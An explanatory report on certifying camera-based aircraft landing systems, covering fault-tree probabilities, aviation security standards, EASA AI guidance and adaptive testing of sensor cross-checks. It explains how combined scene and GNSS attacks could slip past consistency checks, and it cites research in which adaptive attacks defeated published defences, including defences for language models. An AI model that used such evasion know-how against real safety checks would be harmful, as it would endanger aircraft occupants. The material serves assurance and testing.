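Before a landing system can enter service, its maker must show the aviation authority that dangerous failures will be rare enough. A second source of position data makes this much easier, but only if it fails independently of the first, and an attacker who targets both sources removes that independence.

### Probabilities, fault trees and common modes

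Engineers start by listing failure conditions, which describe how a function could fail and what that would do to the aircraft. The European guidance for large aeroplanes, AMC 25.1309, sets a permitted probability for each level of severity.

| Severity | Typical effect | Permitted probability per flight hour | Development assurance level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minor | Slightly more work for the crew | 10⁻³ | D |
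| Major | Much more work, or a significantly smaller safety margin | 10⁻⁵ | C |
| Hazardous | Serious or fatal injuries to a few people | 10⁻⁷ | B |
| Catastrophic | Many deaths, usually with loss of the aircraft | 10⁻⁹ | A |

In addition, no single failure may cause a catastrophe, however unlikely that failure is.

Engineers calculate failure probabilities for hardware but not for conventional software. For software, they rely on disciplined development to keep errors rare and on the system's architecture to limit the harm from any that remain, as EASA explains in Issue 02 of its Concept Paper on machine learning. The development assurance level sets how strict the development must be.

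A fault tree works back from a failure condition to the events that could cause it. If any one of several rare events is enough, engineers add their probabilities. If two events must happen together, engineers multiply the probabilities, provided that the events are independent. For two channels that each give a wrong position on 1 in 10,000 approaches, the result is

$$P_{\text{both}} = p_A\,p_B = 10^{-4} \times 10^{-4} = 10^{-8}$$

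On a two-hour flight with one landing, the probability limit is 2 × 10⁻⁷ for a hazardous failure and 2 × 10⁻⁹ for a catastrophic one. The pair of channels easily meets the hazardous limit but misses the catastrophic one. One channel alone would not meet even the limit for a major failure.

Two SAE International guidelines, ARP4754B on developing aircraft systems and ARP4761A on assessing their safety, require engineers to justify that multiplication. In a common mode analysis, engineers examine each place where the fault tree multiplies probabilities and look for a single cause that could produce all the events at once. The cause might be a shared power supply, a maintenance mistake repeated on both units, or an error in a common specification. They then remove the cause, show that it is acceptable, or add it to the tree as a separate event. For a camera and a GNSS receiver, the analysis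 should cover the links traced earlier, such as GNSS corrections to the inertial unit that the camera uses.

Independence can also lower the required assurance levels. If two independent items must both fail to cause a catastrophe, a designer following ARP4754B can develop both to level B, or one to level A and the other to level C. SAE International's *ARP4754B Clarification Notice* (2026) gives more advice on applying the guideline but adds no requirements.

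EASA restricts this credit for neural networks. Until it has more experience with them, it will not accept a machine-learning component that contains level A or B items, or any reduction of levels within such a component. For a function whose failure could be catastrophic, the only remaining option seems to be a level C network backed by conventional level A equipment. The runtime assurance architecture described earlier has this form.

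### Knight and Leveson's experiment

John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested whether separately written programs fail independently in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming* (1986). Students at two universities wrote 27 versions of a program from the same specification, without working together. The program decided from simulated radar data whether to launch an interceptor. Each version had to pass 200 tests to enter the experiment, and the researchers then ran all the versions on a million more inputs.

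Six versions of the program never failed, and even the worst was right 99% of the time. If the versions had failed independently, two or more would have failed together on about 126 inputs, based on their individual failure rates. They did so on 1,255 inputs, including two on which eight versions failed. Some inputs involved awkward geometry that several programmers had mishandled.

The published counts imply that a majority vote among three versions still failed about 19 times less often than a single version, averaged over every possible group of three. If the versions had failed independently, the vote would have failed about 650 times less often. The experiment covered one small program, so these ratios do not carry over to aircraft sensors, but they show how far multiplying failure probabilities can overstate a real benefit.

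A model that Dave Eckhardt and Larry Lee published in 1985, and that Bev Littlewood and Douglas Miller extended in 1989, explains this result:

$$P_{\text{both}} = p_A\,p_B + \mathrm{Cov}(\theta_A, \theta_B)$$

Here θ is the chance that a channel fails in a particular set of conditions. The covariance is positive if conditions that are hard for one channel also tend to be hard for the other. Suppose two cameras fail only in low sun, which occurs on 1% of approaches, and each then fails independently one time in 100. Each camera fails on 1 in 10,000 approaches overall, but both fail together on 1 in a million, which is 100 times the rate given by multiplying their overall failure rates.

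Low sun does not affect a GNSS receiver, so replacing one of the cameras with GNSS removes the difficulty the cameras share. This is a sound argument for dissimilar redundancy against accidental failures, and a stronger one than the argument for running a second network on the same image.

### Why multiplication fails under attack

An attack adds a term that does not depend on how reliable the two channels normally are:

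$$P_{\text{both}} = p_A\,p_B + a\,s$$

Here a is the share of approaches on which a combined attacker acts, and s is the chance that the attack makes both channels wrong together. If one approach in a million meets such an attacker, who succeeds one time in ten, then

$$P_{\text{both}} = 10^{-8} + (10^{-6} \times 10^{-1}) = 10^{-8} + 10^{-7}$$

Attacks then cause joint failure on 1 in 10 million approaches, which is ten times the accidental rate and half the limit for hazardous failures on a two-hour flight. Making each channel ten times more reliable would cut the rate of accidental joint failure to 1 in 10 billion but leave the rate from attacks unchanged.

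The comparison is even worse for undetected errors. Two accidental errors seldom match, so a cross-check will usually catch them. If each error could fall anywhere within 200 m of the centreline, the two would agree to within the earlier 6.6 m threshold only about 3% of the time. That reduces the rate of undetected accidental errors to about 3 in 10 billion approaches. A successful combined attack makes the errors match on purpose, so on these figures it would be about 300 times as common as an undetected accidental error.

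The attack figures are illustrative. Nobody has publicly reported a combined attack on a landing airliner. Airlines make roughly 40 million flights a year, so one attack per million approaches would mean about 40 attacks a year, four of them successful. The two terms would be equal at about four attacks a year.

Nobody can supply real figures for how often attacks will occur or succeed, and a longer safety record would not provide them. Engineers can estimate a component's failure rate from its history because the component does not react to being measured. Attackers choose their targets and the weather they attack in, learn from published research, and may start or stop for political reasons. A decade without attacks is therefore little evidence about the next year. The success rate also depends on the attacker's knowledge, so a rate measured in a laboratory applies only to the attack the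 researchers tried.

### How the security standards treat intent

Aviation security standards do not require a probability of attack. The main process standard is DO-326A, which EUROCAE, the European aviation standards body, publishes as ED-202A. DO-356A, or ED-203A in Europe, supplies the methods. EASA accepts both through its guidance AMC 20-42, which followed new security requirements for aircraft in 2020. The process runs broadly as follows:

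1. Engineers define the system's boundary and everyone who could reach its interfaces.
2. They identify threat conditions, which are the harmful effects that an attack could have, and rate their severity on the same scale as failure conditions.
3. They trace the routes by which an attacker could cause each effect.
4. They judge how difficult each attack would be, considering such things as preparation, opportunity and equipment.
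5. They add security measures until the remaining risk is acceptable for that severity.
6. They verify the measures by analysis, testing and review.

The result is a judgement of how difficult an attack would be, and more severe effects require stronger protection. The Aerospace Industries Association's *Considering Security of Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning Essential in Aviation* (2024) describes security assurance levels that work like development assurance levels, with level 3 for the more severe threats.

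The process covers what the standards call "intentional unauthorised electronic interaction", which includes malware and forged data but excludes physical attacks and jamming. The following answers for a landing system are based on a plain reading of that definition, although an authority could decide differently for a particular aircraft.

| Attack | Within the security process? |
|---|---|
| Malicious software loaded through a maintenance connection | Yes |
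| Forged SBAS messages | Yes, as forged data |
| Genuine GNSS signals relayed with altered delays | Unclear, because the timing is false but the message is genuine |
| Jamming of GNSS | No |
| False runway made with paint or lights | Probably not, because it is a physical change outside the aircraft |
| Pattern on the ground that exploits a network's errors | Not clearly under the definition, but EASA's AI guidance covers attacks of this kind |

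In its machine learning guidance, EASA tells applicants to consider evasion attacks, its term for small adversarial changes to the input. A convincing false runway is not such a change, so an applicant could follow both documents closely and never analyse the scene attack that is hardest for the camera to detect.

The safety assessment is a reasonable place to deal with these attacks. Certification rules already require engineers to assume that an aircraft will meet lightning and strong fields from radio transmitters, and to show that critical functions survive. Engineers can't lower the calculated probability of failure by factoring in the small chance of meeting a strong transmitter. They could also treat a false runway or a spoofed GNSS position as an outside event that the aircraft must withstand.

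Part-IS, a separate set of European rules, is relevant to attacks that edit the runway record. It requires aviation organisations, including airports and aircraft designers, to protect their own information systems, and it took effect for designers in October 2025.

### What EASA expects of AI monitoring, security and redundancy

Issue 02 goes further than the older standards because a neural network's errors are partly statistical. Applicants must list the network's failure modes and estimate their probabilities conservatively from test results. EASA acknowledges that connecting machine-learning probabilities to safety analysis remains difficult and notes that the usual error bounds are averages. An average over ordinary images does not bound the error on an image an attacker has chosen.

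EASA expects the system to detect inputs outside the conditions the network was designed for, and to keep the aircraft safe when they occur. It notes that detection is much harder for images than for simple sensor readings, and suggests a separate detector for images unlike the training data. Such a detector could catch fog or a meaningless pattern, but it would probably miss a false runway that resembles those in the training data, so it cannot replace a comparison with GNSS or ILS.

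Applicants must identify the security risks specific to machine learning, document how they will reduce them, and verify that the measures work. Besides evasion, the risks include tampering with the training data and querying a network repeatedly to learn its weaknesses. EASA says that no protective measure has proved effective in all cases and that an AI system's protection may weaken faster than that of ordinary aviation equipment. It therefore wants such systems to fail safely when they meet an unforeseen attack. Withdrawing the guidance after an unexplained disagreement is one way to do this.

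EASA says engineers should take particular care to confirm that redundancy brings the expected benefit, for example by checking that items meant to be independent have "uncorrelated errors". This is the right check, but it is hard to do with enough confidence. To show with 95% confidence that two channels fail together on fewer than 1 in 10 million approaches, a manufacturer would need about 30 million independent approaches without a joint failure.

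Causing camera failures deliberately is quicker. If the camera fails on 1 in 10,000 approaches, GNSS must be wrong on at most 1 in 1,000 of those approaches. Showing this would take about 3,000 varied camera failures with no GNSS errors. The failures would have to represent those that occur in service, and the result would still not apply to an attack on both channels.

EASA also wants manufacturers to record data in service and to set thresholds that reveal when a design assumption no longer holds. Independence is one such assumption. An airline could record every difference between the camera and GNSS, including those too small to raise an alarm, and look for airports or weather in which the two sources get worse together.

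The response to an alarm affects how EASA classifies an AI-based system. If the system only gives the pilot information or advice, it is Level 1, assistance to a human. If it decides to land or go around and the pilot can override it, it is Level 2, which brings further requirements. A system on an uncrewed aircraft whose operator has little or no ability to intervene would be Level 3.

### The status of the rules in late 2026

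No binding aviation rule yet tells a manufacturer how much credit a network and its cross-checks deserve.

| Document | Purpose | Status |
|---|---|---|
| EASA Concept Paper, Issue 02 | Guidance for Levels 1 and 2 | Published in March 2024, not binding |
| EASA Concept Paper, Proposed Issue 03 | Adds Level 3 and further kinds of AI | Draft published on 3 June 2026 |
| NPA 2025-07 | General AI specifications for Levels 1 and 2 | Proposed on 10 November 2025, with responses to comments still awaited in September 2026 |
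| Second EASA proposal | Applies the general specifications to individual areas of aviation | Planned for 2026, still to come in September |
| ED-324/ARP6983 | Development and assurance of aircraft systems that use machine learning | Draft, due by 31 December 2026 |

EASA is proposing the general specifications in response to the European Union's AI Act. According to Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation*, they cover AI assurance, human factors and ethics for systems that learn from data by supervised or unsupervised training. These systems include runway detectors, but the specifications don't cover fully automated operation. EASA's terms of reference for the work, *Artificial intelligence trustworthiness*, base the specifications on Issue 02, so the requirements above are a good guide to what may become formal requirements.

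The second proposal matters more for certifying an aircraft. The terms of reference include changes to the rules on initial airworthiness, aerodromes and information security. EASA's *Notices of Proposed Amendment (NPAs)* listed no second AI proposal at the end of May 2026, and AVweb described it as a future step on 10 September. Proposed Issue 03 is further from becoming a rule, since EASA (2026) accepted comments on it until 12 August.

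ED-324/ARP6983 is a joint project of EUROCAE and SAE International. EUROCAE's *Open Consultation for ED-324* (2025) invited public comments on a draft in August 2025. At an FAA meeting that month, SAE International and EUROCAE (2025) gave a publication target of June 2026. *Dependable AI-Assisted Engineering* (2026) records that the document was still a draft on 2 October, and EUROCAE's target is now 31 December 2026.

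The first edition may leave much of the security problem to other documents. In 2024, the Aerospace Industries Association complained that the groups writing AI standards were considering unintentional errors but not attacks, and urged them to add security before publishing. EUROCAE lists a separate report on the information security of AI systems, also a draft due at the end of 2026.

The FAA appears to have no comparable proposal for AI in aircraft. In its 2024 roadmap, the agency favours introducing AI gradually within existing safety processes, beginning with lower-risk uses. Halldale's *Amazon is Shaping Your AI Training Framework* lists the FAA as a member of the group that helped develop Europe's NPA 2025-07. The FAA has also set special conditions on security for individual aircraft designs, and in August 2024 it proposed general security rules similar to Europe's.

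### Whether dissimilar sources deserve credit

The case for giving credit is that a second, dissimilar source makes an attack harder, because someone who can falsify one source may be unable to reach the other. Without credit, manufacturers would have less reason to add a second source and might spend the money on making a single channel more reliable. That channel would meet its accident target but remain open to a single attacker. Under the security standards, a risk can already be judged acceptable because the attack is difficult, so ignoring difficulty in the safety assessment would be inconsistent.

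The case against is that the difficulty of an attack does not establish its probability. Difficulty falls as equipment gets cheaper and researchers publish better methods, while an aircraft may stay in service for 30 years. Expert judgement has also been a poor guide, as the earlier prediction that spoofing would have "minimal" effects showed. Without evidence from attacks on both sources together, any number in the fault tree would be a guess, and multiplying it would make it look far more precise than it is.

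Much of the disagreement is about how much credit a second source should get. Suppose an attacker could mislead a lone camera half the time, but a camera and GNSS together only one time in ten. Adding GNSS would make a successful attack five times less likely, which is worthwhile, but multiplying the accidental failure rates would credit it with a factor of 10,000.

The sceptics have the better argument about numbers, but a designer can still give the second source some credit. For accidental failures, the normal multiplication is justified once a common mode analysis and test data support it. For attacks, the designer can state what happens if an attack occurs. In the earlier example at 1 km, a manufacturer could claim that the camera and SBAS comparison catches 99.9% of sideways errors of 11 m or more, provided the attacker can alter only one source. Testing can support or refute that claim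 without an estimate of how often attacks happen.

Aviation already uses conditional limits of this kind. Guidance on engine failures assumes that a large piece of a broken disc leaves the engine, and allows no more than a 1 in 20 chance that this causes a catastrophe. An authority could set a limit for a deceived landing system in the same way, though the appropriate figure may be very different.

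Such a claim does not cover a combined attack on the sensors. The manufacturer would have to argue in the security assessment that the attack is difficult enough, state what equipment and access it assumes the attacker lacks, and review the argument when those assumptions change. If the authority does not accept the argument, the aircraft needs another source that the attacker cannot reach, or a restriction on when it may use the camera for landing.

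## Testing the checks against an attacker who knows them

Suppose a manufacturer claims that its camera and SBAS comparison catches 99.9% of sideways errors of 11 m or more. To test that claim, someone who knows how the check works has to try hard to find errors that get past it, as a capable attacker would.

### Why older attacks overstate protection

Researchers often test a new defence with attacks that existed before it and so were not designed to evade it. For example, Valentin and colleagues tested their residual check with a 184 m error that the network had made by accident. A harder test uses an adaptive attack, which *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) defines as one built after the defence is complete. The attacker uses knowledge of the defence and is restricted only by the stated limits on access.

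Even an adaptive test can be too weak. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues got past all thirteen published neural network defences they examined, nearly all of which had already been tested against adaptive attacks. Their attacks were simpler than those the original testers had used. For one defence, which combined several image classifiers, the measured accuracy depended on how thoroughly the tester searched for harmful changes to each image.

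| Search | Images still classified correctly |
|---|---|
| As in the original test | 48% |
| Larger steps | 26% |
| Larger steps, 50 of them | 20% |
| Larger steps, 250 of them | 10% |
| The same, with three attempts per image | 7% |
| A second search method added and repeated | 0% |

Another of the thirteen defenses is much like a check between video frames. It compares a speech recogniser's transcript of the first part of a recording with the start of its transcript of the whole recording. Tramèr and colleagues fooled both the recogniser and the check every time, and their typical change to the sound was only about 12% larger than without the check.

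*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) found the same problem in language models. Adaptive attacks beat 12 defences, most of them over 90% of the time, although the original evaluations had reported attack success rates near zero for most of them. In drone tracking, PercepGuard raised almost no alarms against the umbrella patterns that Xie and colleagues designed to look consistent.

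A cross-check is harder to defeat when it uses a source the attacker cannot influence. An attacker's search can still find the largest error that fits within the check's tolerance, and an assessor needs to know how large that error is.

### A test procedure

1. Write down which sources the attacker can alter, by how much and from what point in the approach. Assume that the attacker knows the network, the thresholds and the filter settings. Test scene, radio and combined attackers separately, and include a scene attacker during a GNSS outage.
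2. Fix the design, including every threshold. If anything changes later, repeat the steps below.
3. Search for the most harmful attack within the stated limits, with all the checks running.
4. Fly each candidate attack in closed loop, which means that the autopilot follows the false estimate and the aircraft's movement changes what the sensors measure.
5. Test the best attacks on new approaches, with runways, weather, gusts and sensor errors that the search did not use.
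6. Fly the same approaches without an attack.
7. Record the results in the table below.

| Result | Compare it with |
|---|---|
| Largest error without a timely alarm | The alert limit |
| Time from exceeding the alert limit to the alarm | 6 seconds for Category I |
| Height at the alarm, and the lowest height afterwards | The height needed for a safe go-around |
| Share of clean approaches with a false alarm | The continuity limit, such as 1 in 10,000 |

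An approach counts as a miss if the error exceeds the alert limit and no alarm comes within the permitted delay.

The search in step 3 needs a score that tells it when it is getting closer to a miss. One suitable score is

$$J = \min\left(\frac{|e|}{L}-1,\;\; 1-\frac{T_1}{\tau_1},\;\; \dots,\;\; 1-\frac{T_m}{\tau_m}\right)$$

Here e is the position error and L is the alert limit. For each check, T is the highest value it reaches before an alarm would come too late, and τ is its threshold. J is positive only if the error exceeds the limit and no check raises an alarm in time.

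With an alert limit of 40 m and the earlier camera and SBAS threshold of 6.6 m, a scene attacker who shifts the camera position by 60 m fails, because the first term is 0.5 but the comparison term is about −8. A combined attacker who also shifts GNSS by 57 m succeeds, because the two positions then differ by only 3 m and J is 0.5. Guidance all the way to a 45 m wide runway would need a much smaller alert limit.

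Tramèr and colleagues found that many testers used scores that could improve without making the attack stronger. They also recommend trying substantially different search methods, since similar ones tend to get stuck in the same places.

Two quick tests can show that a search is too weak. The first gives the simulated attacker unlimited access to every source. If the attack still fails, the search is probably at fault. The second compares the adaptive attack with one that ignores the checks. The adaptive attack should nearly always do substantially better.

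*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* also recommends scoring each image by whichever attack works best on it. If one attack succeeds on 10% of approaches and another on a different 10%, an attacker who can tell which to use will succeed on 20%.

### Why the aircraft has to respond

In an open-loop test, the aircraft follows a fixed path whatever the software calculates. If an attack shifts the camera-based estimate of the aircraft's position 10 m to the left, a real autopilot will steer 10 m to the right. The camera then views the runway from a different position, and an attack pattern that worked from the centreline may stop working.

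Wang, Luo and colleagues (2023), in *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?*, found that attacks that often worked on single frames could fail in closed-loop driving. They measured how often altered stop signs escaped detection in real road video, then applied those rates to a simulated car. The most effective attack hid the sign more than 70% of the time, but the car still stopped on every run at 25 to 35 miles an hour. The attacks were weakest near the sign, so the tracker had found it before the car needed to brake. Designing the attack for the whole system raised the rate of stop-sign violations by around 70 percentage points.

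Single-frame tests can therefore overstate the effectiveness of attacks as well as defences. The result for the original attacks is less certain than it looks, because the researchers made only ten runs at each speed, and ten runs without a violation are consistent with a true violation rate as high as 26%. The simulator also dropped detections at random, whereas real errors often last for several frames and are harder for a tracker to bridge.

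### How many approaches to fly

If an attack has a true miss rate of p, the chance of seeing no misses in n independent approaches is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this chance to 5% gives the highest miss rate that the result supports at 95% confidence:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

Showing a miss rate below 1 in 1,000 therefore takes about 3,000 approaches, or more if some of them are misses.

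| Misses seen | Approaches needed to support 1 in 1,000 |
|---|---|
| 0 | 3,000 |
| 1 | 4,700 |
| 2 | 6,300 |
| 5 | 10,500 |

The same arithmetic applies to the size of the undetected error. After 3,000 approaches, a tester can be 95% confident that in at least 99.9% of similar approaches, this error would be no larger than the largest one seen.

At 80 seconds each, 3,000 approaches take 67 hours of simulated flight. Searching for an attack by trying 1,000 candidates on 100 approaches each would take about 93 days, or roughly one day on 100 computers running in real time.

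These figures hold only for the attacks tested. A tester can sample weather and sensor errors at random, but there is no known population of attacks to sample from. If someone later finds a better attack, the checks could miss it nearly every time, whatever the earlier trials showed.

The approaches must also be independent. If the choice of runway largely decides whether an attack works, 3,000 approaches to six runways provide little more evidence than six trials. Six trials without a miss support only the claim that the miss rate is below 39%. Retesting also weakens the evidence. A system with a true miss rate of 1 in 1,000 has a 5% chance of passing the 3,000-approach test, but if its designer runs the test ten times, making small, ineffective changes between runs, the chance of at least one pass is about 40%.

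Checking the false-alarm limit of 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000 clean approaches without a false alarm. If heavy rain affects 1% of them, the test includes only 300 rainy approaches, enough to show only that the false-alarm rate in rain is at most 1%. A designer who expects rain to raise the false-alarm rate should test it separately.

### A search for landing failures

Falsification is a testing method in which a program searches for conditions that make a system break a stated rule. In *Falsification of a Vision-based Automatic Landing System*, Shoouri, Jalili and colleagues used it on a twin-engine Beechcraft Baron 58 in the X-Plane flight simulator.

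Their landing system used a neural network to find the runway. It then matched the image to reference pictures from the ideal approach path to locate the corners, and solved for the pose. When a corner jumped too far between frames, a Kalman filter replaced it with its own prediction. The camera's height estimates were less reliable, so the researchers also tested the system with height from a barometer. An automatic controller used the results to steer.

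The researchers set limits on forward, sideways and vertical speed, and on deviation from the centreline and glide path. A program called Breach then searched for sensor errors that would make the aircraft exceed these limits. In the first tests, the controller received the true position plus an error in one quantity at a time. It tolerated errors of up to 6.5 m sideways and 15% in distance. The camera's average errors were much smaller, about 0.3 m sideways and 4.4 m in distance, and the system stayed within all the limits when it started on the glide path.

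Failures appeared when the aircraft started away from the correct path. The researchers tried a grid of 441 starting offsets, up to 10 m sideways and vertically.

| Position source | Sideways offsets without a failure | Vertical offsets without a failure |
|---|---|---|
| True position | −6 to 7 m | −9 to 8 m |
| Camera | −4 to 6 m | −7 to 6 m |

Large sideways offsets tended to break the sideways speed limit, and large vertical offsets tended to break the vertical speed limit. In some runs, the aircraft swung about so severely that the runway left the camera's view and the vision system stopped producing usable output. An open-loop test would have missed this failure because the aircraft's response caused it.

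The study is a good model for a test but weak evidence of safety. Breach tried only five samples for each size of error. If these had been random trials, five passes would have supported only a failure rate below 45%. The tests covered the last 800 m of the approach, with no wind and no attacker. One rule was also too loose, since its formula allowed an aircraft to cross the threshold 106 m from the centreline.

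A tester could adapt the method for security by replacing the sensor noise with the false positions that each class of attacker could cause, then searching for the highest J. The search should change several sources together, because errors in one quantity at a time cannot represent a combined attack. It should also run the real vision software, as the landing simulation in *Refining Perception Contracts* (2023) does.

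### Simulators and image datasets

PASS, the October 2026 approach simulator from Zhu and colleagues, supplies much of the data such a test needs. It can vary the light, the weather and objects that block the view while keeping the flight path the same. It can also give the software the wrong camera calibration, or alter the stored runway record without changing the picture, which makes it suitable for testing the runway-record errors described earlier.

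PASS replays fixed, mostly straight-in flight paths, so the aircraft does not respond to a false position. PASS does not yet cover touchdown. The paper describes no attacks, and a tester would have to add GNSS and ILS data.

The PASS experiments also show that many runs can come from few independent flights. Zhu and colleagues ran two position-estimating programs 72 times, but on overlapping parts of only three approaches. They state that repeated runs do not count as independent flights.

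Zhu and colleagues also compared 404 simulated images with 469 real ones. In five selected comparisons, 90% to 95% of the simulated images resembled the correct type of airport, such as desert or coastal, more than at least two of the three other types. This suggests that the simulated scenes look broadly realistic, but it does not show that a network would make the same errors on them as on real images. Zhu and colleagues say that PASS does not replace validation with real flights.

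Runway image datasets such as LARD are useful for testing the detector and the residual check, but unconnected still images cannot show how an error grows, how soon an alarm comes or what the aircraft does next. Bougacha and colleagues write that landing studies typically rely on private data or a single simulator, and rarely describe the conditions their data cover in detail. An assessor then cannot tell whether a reported false-alarm rate accounts for rain or low sun.

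How the tester adds an attack to the images also affects the results. In *ALLUDE*, Phute, Greenhalgh and colleagues (2026) criticise the common practice of pasting a pattern onto each image after the simulator has drawn it. The pattern does not respond properly to light and can shift by a few pixels between frames. They argue that this makes attacks look too strong. When testing a check that compares frames, it could instead make attacks look too weak, because the artificial shifts would make them easier to detect.

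Phute and colleagues instead put the patterns into the simulated scene. Existing vehicle attacks became less effective in varied weather and with a moving camera. In 14 of 100 sampled settings, the detector missed the object even when there was no attack, so step 6 repeats each approach without an attack.

### Flight tests with injected errors

A flight test can add false measurements in software, so nobody has to transmit a false signal. *A real/fast-time simulator for impact assessment of spoofing & jamming attacks* (Iudice, Pascarella and colleagues, 2024) describes such a test on a modified Tecnam P92 light aircraft. Software changed the real satellite measurements before they reached an experimental navigation unit, which did not control the aircraft. One simulated attack supplied delayed satellite signals for about three minutes, and another jammed all the satellite signals for just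 over two.

This method combines a controlled attack with real vibration, gusts and inertial errors, but the test is still open-loop. It also bypasses the receiver, so it cannot show whether the receiver would have accepted the false signals. Iudice and colleagues showed that the simulator worked but did not report how often the navigation unit detected an attack.

A similar test for vision-based landing could alter the camera's video on board while a safety pilot flies. Flying 3,000 trials for each attack would be too expensive, so flights are better used to check, on a smaller set of approaches, that the simulator correctly predicts sensor errors, alarm times and false-alarm rates.

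### Signs of a weak evaluation

| Sign | Why it misleads |
|---|---|
| The attacks are older than the check | Nothing in them tries to avoid it |
| An adaptive attack does no better than an unaware one | The search was probably too weak |
| The test uses single frames | It cannot show slow drift or time to detection |
| The aircraft follows a fixed path | The test misses failures caused by the aircraft's response |
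| The tester altered only one source at a time | The result says nothing about a combined attacker |
| The report gives only an average detection rate | The average can hide one attack that always succeeds |
| Repeated runs count as separate trials | The confidence is too high |
| Clean approaches were all in good weather | The false-alarm rate is too low |
| The tester set thresholds using the test attacks | The check may fail on smaller or different errors |

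A poor check can score perfectly if the designer tunes its threshold on the test attacks. Suppose the camera and GNSS position estimates differ by at most 5 m on clean approaches, and every test attack shifts the camera estimate by 200 m. A threshold of 100 m separates the two groups perfectly, but an attacker who knows the threshold can shift the estimate by 90 m undetected. The designer should set the threshold from the clean approaches and the alert limit, then run the final test on separate approaches.
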